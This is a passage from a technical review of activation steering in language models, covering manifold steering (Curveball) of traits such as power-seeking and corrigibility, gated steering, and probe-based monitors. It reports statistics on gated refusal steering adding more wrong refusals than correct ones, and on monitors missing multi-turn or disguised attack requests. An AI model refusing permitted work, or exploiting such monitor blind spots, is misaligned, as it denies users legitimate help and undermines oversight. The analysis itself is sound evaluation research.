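Its main tool is kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions in which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after expanding the data with products of their coordinates, here up to products of two or three, so that a straight line among the expanded coordinates can correspond to a curve in activation space. Curveball keeps 20 of the resulting components. Write φ(h) for those 20 numbers, φ⁻¹ for an approximate map back to activations, and z for the normalised difference between the two classes' average components. The update is

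h′ = h + φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

The last two terms form a local step, since the same move along z can shift the activation differently at each h. The part of h that the 20 components don't capture is unchanged.

Raval and colleagues tested four behaviours with multiple-choice questions and four tones with open-ended answers. The table shows each method's largest increase. Increases are in percentage points of probability for the behaviours and in points on a judge model's 100-point scale for the tones.

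| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
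| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

On Llama, Curveball and linear steering each did better on four concepts, although the paper's summary describes Curveball's improvement as consistent. Compared with linear steering, Curveball nearly tripled the effect on power-seeking but reduced the effect on rudeness by more than two thirds. On Phi, Curveball did better on six concepts, tied on one and did worse on one. Much of that advantage comes from the multiple-choice questions, where linear steering had almost no effect. Yet linear steering raised the tone scores on the same model by 61 to 90 points, so its failure on the other four concepts needs a more specific explanation than that straight directions are generally unsuitable.

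In the tests on synthetic spheres, Curveball came at least as close to the target as linear steering in 72.9% of conditions. Raval and colleagues raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere but tested the same range of steering strengths each time. A step of a given length is larger relative to a small sphere, so a straight push overshoots more easily. Part of linear steering's poor results on small spheres may therefore reflect steps that were too long for the data. The inverse map in this experiment also returns a weighted average of training points, so its output stays near them even when the requested step is extreme.

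### Whether the evidence shows curvature or clusters

Raval and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that activations for behaviours bend. One is the distortion ratio, which compares curved and straight distances. A decoder can raise this ratio by stretching space without bending it. Training also pushes the autoencoders' compressed coordinates towards a standard spread, however widely the activations vary, so a concept with more varied activations could have a higher ratio without bending more.

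Dividing by the straight-line distance between the activations, instead of between their compressed coordinates, would remove both problems. On the weekday circle, this version of the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days, 1.38 for days three apart and 1.57 for opposite points. The ratio is therefore fairly modest even on a full circle, and an estimate of path length would need to be accurate to within a few per cent to detect the bend between neighbouring days.

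The cluster analysis is more direct. Raval and colleagues took Llama's activations for answers that lack corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and grouped them with k-means. They then computed a separate vector from each group to its matching positive examples. These vectors pointed well away from the global one and fell into two clumps. But Raval and colleagues never steered with them, so we don't know whether each would have worked better than the global vector in its own group. Linear steering also did better than Curveball for corrigibility on Llama, which makes this case an odd choice for explaining why Curveball works.

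Grouping by starting activation can create different vectors even when a single direction is correct everywhere. Suppose every positive activation equals a common point plus b, a vector of length 1, and every negative activation equals the same point plus random noise, with standard deviation 1, at right angles to b. If we split the negatives into two groups by the sign of the noise, the average noise in the groups is +0.8 and −0.8. The vectors from the group means to the positives then lean 39° to either side of b and are 77° apart, although the behaviour is the same in both groups.

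The answer letters may have the same effect. These questions have options A and B in shuffled order, so the answer is "A" in some negative examples and "B" in others. If k-means separates those, one group's vector would contain the change from A to B and the other's the change from B to A, producing two clumps. This would also explain why the cluster structure was clearer for the four multiple-choice behaviours than for the four tones, which have no answer letters. Computing the vectors separately for each letter would settle this with little computation.

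The third kind of evidence comes from Curveball's own steps, where a small move along z produced shifts in several directions. A histogram of the shifts' cosines with the global vector had more than one peak. Multiple peaks don't distinguish clusters from a curve. Two clusters can produce two peaks, but so can points spread evenly around a circle, because their cosines with a fixed vector concentrate near 1 and −1.

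The shifts also varied in length. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, activations that started further from their positive partners tended to get longer shifts, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0 and 0.14 for the four tones. Curveball beat linear steering on the three behaviours with clearly positive correlations, and Raval and colleagues suggest checking the correlation to decide when to use their method. The gains could also come from adapting the strength. The natural control would be a fixed direction with Curveball's step length at each activation, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

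This evidence makes it likely that one vector with one strength is a poor fit for some of these behaviours, but it doesn't establish that the activations follow a curve. Showing that would require natural activations that fill the space between the supposed clusters, with directions that turn gradually across it. Varying the mean of a number list makes such a test possible.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

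No study found so far compares gated, cluster-based and manifold steering on the same task. Studies test gated methods on toxicity and refusal, cluster-based methods on truthfulness, and manifold methods on weekdays, months, letters and ages.

Most of the results are measured against linear steering, but they can't be compared through that baseline because its implementation differs between experiments. In the toxicity experiments, linear steering adds αv to the existing activation. In the weekday experiments, it replaces the activation with a point on the line between two centroids. The effects also can't be compared directly, because a 2.8-fold fall in energy and a 40% fall in toxicity have no common unit.

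For a task such as "turn the answer into Thursday", a region method that moves the activation to Thursday's centroid should perform about as well as a spline, since both insert almost the same activation. For "one day later", seven regional vectors can cover every day of the week, which a single gated vector can't do. The spline's advantage over those seven vectors should be small for weekdays and grow when the stored points are sparse and the positions between them matter, as with the means of 300 to 700. These predictions come from geometry, and a noisy fit could overturn them.

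Weekdays would be a good case for testing the path of straight segments and the regional vectors against the spline, because the correct direction is known for every input. Both methods are missing from the current comparison, and both can use the centroids that the spline already requires. A fair comparison would also have to match the methods on strength and side effects.

### Dates and refusals

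Fitting a spline requires centroids, an order for them, and a decision about whether the curve closes into a loop. The calendar supplies all three, but researchers would have to define them for refusal. They could order requests by how harmful they are, or answers by how firmly they decline, from full help through partial help with warnings to a flat refusal. Activations ordered by harmfulness might not form the same curve as activations ordered by firmness. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts that remain untested.

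Recent work suggests that the number of directions needed to steer refusal depends on the kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) examines how many directions a method needs to control a behaviour reliably, which includes both inducing it by adding a vector and suppressing it by removing one. For refusals that safety training triggers, one direction is enough, and several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five-dimensional subspaces don't capture all of the variation that steering can use.

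When a single direction is sufficient, a curve can improve little, which fits AlphaSteer's success in keeping refusal's direction fixed and learning only the strength. One possible explanation for the failure of five dimensions is that general refusals follow a simple but strongly curved path. A curve with one coordinate can wind through many dimensions, just as the weekday circle needs two. Another is that general refusals are a mixed group with many separate straight directions, such as one for missing information and another for a request outside the model's role. A spline would help in the first case but mislead in the second, because it would treat the space between unrelated reasons for refusing as a continuous path.

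Steering against sycophancy can fail for a different reason. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector meant to reduce deference to the user reduced agreement in general, including agreement with factually correct statements. The model's activations distinguished deference from justified agreement, but the steering didn't use that distinction. Following a curve from "agree" to "disagree" wouldn't help if moving along it reduces both kinds of agreement. Applying the vector only when the user is wrong addresses the problem more directly, provided that a probe can recognise those cases in new conversations.

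## Measuring what conditional steering costs in reliability

Conditional steering can fail at each decision it adds. The gate can miss an input that needed steering or open on one that didn't. Even when the gate is right, the vector can fail, for example through anti-steering. Two nearly identical inputs can also be steered very differently if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary where the method turns steering on or switches regional vectors. An overall success rate combines these errors, so it doesn't show which part of the method needs fixing.

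### Separating gate errors from vector errors

Suppose the gate opens on a share p of the inputs that call for steering. The model behaves as intended on a share s of those inputs when steered and on a share b when unsteered. Then

success on triggering inputs = ps + (1 − p)b

With p = 0.8, s = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.76. A perfect gate would raise it to 0.90, while a vector that never failed would raise it only to 0.84, so improving the gate can help more here. The same formula applies to inputs that don't need steering, with the false-alarm rate in place of p.

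The formula assumes that the gate's misses have nothing to do with how well steering works on an input. Without that assumption it needs another term:

success = ps + (1 − p)b + Cov(G, S − B)

G is 1 if the gate opens on an input and 0 otherwise. S records whether the model behaves as intended on that input with steering, and B records whether it does so without steering. The covariance is positive if the gate tends to open on inputs where steering helps most.

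This is likely when the same examples produced both the gate and the vector. *GAPS*, for instance, estimates all the statistics for its coordinate gates from the activations that produce v. Suppose the toxic training examples are all insults, but 20% of the toxic inputs in deployment are politely worded threats and the rest are insults. The gate catches every insult and no threats. Steering works on 95% of insults but would work on only 30% of threats, because v steers away from insults. If the unsteered model behaves well 20% of the time on both, overall success is 0.80. Measuring s only where the gate opened would give 0.95, which overestimates what a perfect gate could achieve. Steering the missed inputs too would give the correct figure, 0.82.

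CAST has less of this overlap, because Lee and colleagues built its two vectors from different contrasts, although both used instructions from Alpaca.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran an experiment that separates gate errors from vector errors. Their prompts pair six nouns with six action words, add 256 tokens of code-like filler, and ask which action goes with one of the nouns. A probe reads the answer from an intermediate activation. If it disagrees with the model's answer, the method applies

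h′ = h + 0.5|h|u

where u is the direction from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. If the two agree, there is no difference to add, so the disagreement acts as the gate.

Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. But the method kept only 64% to 97% of the answers that had been right, depending on the model, because the probe sometimes predicted the wrong answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues then replaced the probe's answer with the true one. This version can't damage a right answer, since the true answer then matches the model's. It repaired between 18% and 100% of the wrong answers. The 18% was for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, where steering at that layer has too little effect to fix most errors, even with a perfect probe.

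Jumps at boundaries need their own measurement. When a hard gate opens, the update changes by α|v|. Crossing between two regions whose vectors have equal length and point φ degrees apart changes it by

2α|v| sin(φ/2)

If two regions use steering vectors of equal length that point 60° apart, crossing the border between them changes the added vector by α|v|, as much as switching steering on or off. To find out how often such jumps affect answers, a tester can reword prompts without changing their meaning, count how often the gate or region changes, and compare the answers when it does. Making the gate continuous smooths the change but doesn't make the gate more accurate.

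### When the condition is rare

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The table applies the refusal rates they measured on Hermes 2 Pro to 10,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful.

| Prompts | Number | Refused unsteered | Refused with CAST | Added by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 19 | 83 | 64 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 | 238 | 139 |

Steering adds more than two wrong refusals for every correct one. It would add equal numbers of each if 2.1% of prompts were harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful, it would add about 22 wrong refusals for every correct one.

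This could still be worthwhile, because CAST raises the share of refusals that are correct from 16% to 26%. The figure of 139 is a rough estimate based on seven extra refusals among 500 test prompts. A 95% confidence interval for that rate corresponds to 56 to 283 wrong refusals.

A gate that takes rarity into account should open when

P(h | harmful) / P(h | harmless) > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

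where π is the share of prompts that are harmful. With balanced classes and equal costs, the right-hand side is 1, which is the assumption in the posterior gate of *GAPS*. At π = 1% it is 99. For a single coordinate whose two averages lie 0.4 standard deviations apart, the value would have to be 11.5 standard deviations past the midpoint to reach that ratio. Coordinate gates therefore can't cope with a rare condition by themselves.

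In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because such requests are rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold. CAST's F1 criterion weights the two errors equally.

### False alarms over many tokens

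Checking every token gives the gate many chances to open by mistake. If each of n independent tokens has a false-alarm rate q, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.1% and n = 500, the chance that an answer contains a false alarm is 39%. That would affect about 3,900 of the answers to the 9,900 harmless prompts above.

Tokens in real text aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, and attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones, so an unusual passage tends to produce several false alarms together. If false alarms always came in runs of ten and the average rate stayed at 0.1%, only about 5% of answers would contain any, but each of those answers would have at least ten wrongly steered tokens.

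The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long and how strongly the gate steers after it opens. If the gate stays open until the end of the answer, one false alarm steers the rest of the answer. A continuous gate that rises to 0.3 for one token of a 500-token answer applies only 0.06% of the total steering that full strength on every token would. This may not change the answer unless the token comes at the start, where brief steering can be enough to cause a refusal.

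Kramár and colleagues' results show this accumulation in practice. They combined the token scores from a linear probe in two ways. One method averages the scores over the whole prompt. The other keeps a running average,

Eⱼ = ½(w · hⱼ) + ½Eⱼ₋₁

and uses its highest value. On short ordinary prompts, both raised false alarms about 1% of the time. They then tested coding prompts with an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The overall average still raised false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of attacks because the rest of the text diluted them. The highest running average missed only 1.7% of attacks but raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless prompts.

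A better way of combining scores avoided much of this conflict. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. On the long prompts it raised false alarms 1.2% of the time and missed 3.0% of attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

These probes monitor prompts and don't steer, so the results apply only to the gate. They suggest that a gate that works well on short prompts needs a separate test at the prompt lengths expected in use.

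### Gates in unfamiliar contexts

Long prompts are one of several changes in input that can cause a gate to make errors. Kramár and colleagues also tested harmless security questions that resemble attacks, conversations that turn malicious over several messages, and conversations that seem about to turn malicious but don't. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary prompts | False alarms: near-miss prompts | False alarms: near-miss conversations | Missed: single-prompt attacks | Missed: attacks over a conversation |
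|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 63.3 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 |

All four detectors raised false alarms on about 1% of ordinary prompts or fewer, but on at least 6.7% of near-miss prompts. The detectors differed more on conversations, where the one using the highest running average caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. That set apparently had only 61 conversations, since every published rate is a multiple of 1/61.

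The probes had trained on other examples of near-miss prompts and conversations, so they could perform worse in contexts missing from their training data. One attention-based probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts after training only on short ones, and 1.3% after training on long ones as well. The extra data multiplied the training cost by 22. Every detector also missed some disguised requests.

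A smaller change of subject can also weaken a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe fitted on MATH had an AUROC of 63.0% on GSM8K, where 50% is chance, although both datasets consist of maths problems. A probe fitted on activations expressed relative to a set of reference examples reached 75.3%. On data about harmful content, however, the reference examples brought no improvement on average, with an AUROC of 77.9% against 78.3% for the standard probe.

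Some probes hold up better when the text changes. Ravulapalli and colleagues froze their probes and tested them on six models with new vocabulary, new distracting prose or a different amount of filler. Under each change, and in every model, a score based on whether the probe disagreed with the model still detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did. When two changes were combined, the score still did better in five of the six models. This comparison doesn't show that the probes stayed as accurate, because both detectors could have become worse.

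Dalili and colleagues tested a gate that should close on unfamiliar inputs. They calibrated it on TruthfulQA, where its average value was 0.85, and then ran it on four other question sets.

| Question set | Average gate value, first model | Average gate value, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | less than 0.001 |

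The gate closed almost completely on maths and multiple-choice tests but stayed partly open on the two sets of short factual questions, which look more like TruthfulQA. Testing only on subjects far from TruthfulQA would have made the gate look nearly perfect. The partial opening may have done little harm, since Qwen 2.5 7B kept its unsteered accuracy on the sets other than TruthfulQA.

These experiments measure detection, or a gate's value. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what gated steering does to behaviours it wasn't meant to change. They steered three models to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, with and without a gate like CAST's, and calculated side effects as

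√(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

over the tests of all other behaviours. The fairest comparison for the gate is with settings that also had no other protection against side effects. There the gate reduced side effects while keeping the intended effect about as large or making it larger.

The gate worked less well for bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the bias prompts resembling the Alpaca prompts used for calibration, which made the gate open too often. Gated steering against hallucinations that contradict a text the model has been given also made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements. A closed gate would have left those answers unchanged, so the gate must have opened on many prompts unrelated to the intended condition.

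Steering tuned in one language can degrade text in another, even when it still has its intended effect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength on English prompts and then used it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The target concept often appeared as reliably as before, but answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question. Checking only for the concept would not have revealed this decline.

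### Comparing methods at the same capability cost

A steering method can look more effective than others because its designers allowed it to do more damage to the model's capabilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared CAST with other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using each method at the strength that gave the most steering. The table shows each method's average score for three traits (power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, each rated from 1 to 4) and its average score on four capability tests.

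| Method | What it changes | Traits | Truthfulness (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| CAA | Adds a fixed vector to the residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST | Adds a vector when a gate opens | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SADI | Builds the vector from the current input | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| DISCO-Q | Adds a fixed vector to attention queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
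| SKOP | Adds a trimmed vector to attention queries | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

CAST achieved about 40% of CAA's gain on both the traits and truthfulness, with 53% of CAA's capability loss. The two methods probably used different steering strengths, so these percentages don't measure how often CAST's gate opened. If the vector and strength had been the same, they would imply that the gate opened less often on inputs that called for steering than on those that didn't. CAST's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75% to 42%, so its gate must have opened on at least a third of those maths questions, apart from any random variation in the answers. The gate opening on maths questions may also explain CAST's zero scores on maths in Sheng and colleagues' experiments.

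Luo and colleagues tuned the strength for steering alone, so the table can't be used to rank the methods at a given loss of capability. A weaker CAA vector might have kept more capability than CAST for the same effect on behaviour. Two comparisons are more informative because the steering effects nearly match. SADI changed behaviour about as much as CAA and scored more than twice as high on capability, which supports letting the vector depend on the input. SKOP matched DISCO-Q on steering and scored twice as high on capability, but it did so without a gate.

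SKOP, which stands for Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, removes the part of the vector that most disturbs attention. An attention head compares a query q from the current token with a key kⱼ from each token it can read. Adding λr to the query changes the score for token j by

λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of coordinates in the head. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those weights unchanged. Steering the query therefore works only by changing some scores relative to others. Luo and colleagues found that it often draws attention away from the few tokens that normally receive 80% of it. In one example, a steered model claimed that the price of a pizza was missing from a maths question that stated it.

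SKOP removes only the directions that most strongly shift attention from important tokens to the rest, and only in the 20% of heads at greatest risk, because removing all changes in attention would also remove the steering. It may therefore be possible to reduce capability loss by repairing the vector instead of deciding when to apply it.

A fixed vector can fail on long prompts even when no gate is involved. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks while it searched for a fact in a long text. As the text grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, the share of answers in quotation marks fell from 89% to 36% with DISCO-Q and from 85% to 72% with SKOP. At the longest length, the model found the right fact 98% of the time unsteered, 73% with DISCO-Q and 88% with SKOP. Luo and colleagues left out conditional methods because these had little effect on this task, so the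 results don't show how a working gate would perform at these lengths.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring each method's effect and side effects over a range of strengths. No method made the models express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects. This includes PSR, which uses a learned gate to set the steering strength at each token. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the version of PSR that acts at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across normalised measures of side effects.

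These tests required the concept in every answer, so a gate gained nothing by withholding steering. Lee and colleagues used a task more favourable to gating, in which they restricted a model to one topic. CAST beat a prompt with the same instruction on most topics. However, their prompt was a simple instruction, whereas Yang and colleagues had a language model write a suitable prompt for each concept.

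### An acceptance test

A test of a new method should start with a fixed vector and add one kind of flexibility at a time, moving to a gated vector, a scaled vector, regional vectors and finally a fitted curve. Each step has to improve on the one before at the same loss of capability.

Three controls help to explain the results. A perfect gate uses the true label to decide whether to steer. For a method that decides once per prompt, this control takes no extra computation, because the tester can combine steered answers to the triggering prompts with unsteered answers to the rest. A shuffled gate assigns the fitted gate's decisions to random inputs, so it steers equally often but without regard to the condition. A prompting baseline uses a written instruction to request the behaviour and state when it should appear.

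| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector and a random vector of the same length | Whether the direction matters |
| Fixed vector and prompting | Whether steering adds anything to a written instruction |
| Fitted gate and shuffled gate | The benefit of choosing the right inputs, as opposed to steering less often |
| Perfect gate and fitted gate | The cost of missed conditions and false alarms |
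| Perfect gate and complete success on triggering inputs | Failures of the vector after a correct detection |
| Scaled vector and the same strengths shuffled among steered inputs | Whether the amount has to suit the input |
| Regional vectors and the same vectors assigned to the wrong regions | Whether the direction has to suit the input |
| Fitted curve and regional vectors | Whether positions between the regions matter |

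A token-level gate should be shuffled within each answer, so that every answer gets the same total amount of steering as before. To account for noise, a regional method also needs a control that uses a pooled vector built from only as many examples as one region has. The test should include a fitted curve only if the concept determines the order of the points along it.

The capability limit has to apply separately to steered inputs. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test with four options per question, and the gate opens on 5% of the questions. Steering could cut accuracy on those questions to 25%, the level of random guessing, and the overall score would fall by only 2.25 points, within the 3% limit that several of the toxicity comparisons use. One limit should therefore cover ordinary inputs with the gate working normally, and another should cover fluency and accuracy on inputs that open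 the gate.

The test inputs should include near misses, which resemble the condition without meeting it. They should also include whole topics, languages, formats and conversation lengths that weren't used to fit the vector or gate, or to choose the threshold. A random split of one dataset doesn't provide these, because both parts share the same style.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large test set. If a gate never opens on n harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Zero false alarms on 500 prompts is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms.

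Results for the worst group matter more than the average. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6% across all their tests, yet it missed 26% of attacks that developed over a conversation. But the worst group in a small test will look bad partly by chance. If ten groups of 100 prompts each have a true error rate of 5%, the worst will typically show about 8%. The tester should retest the worst group on new prompts before rejecting the method or adding another region to repair it.
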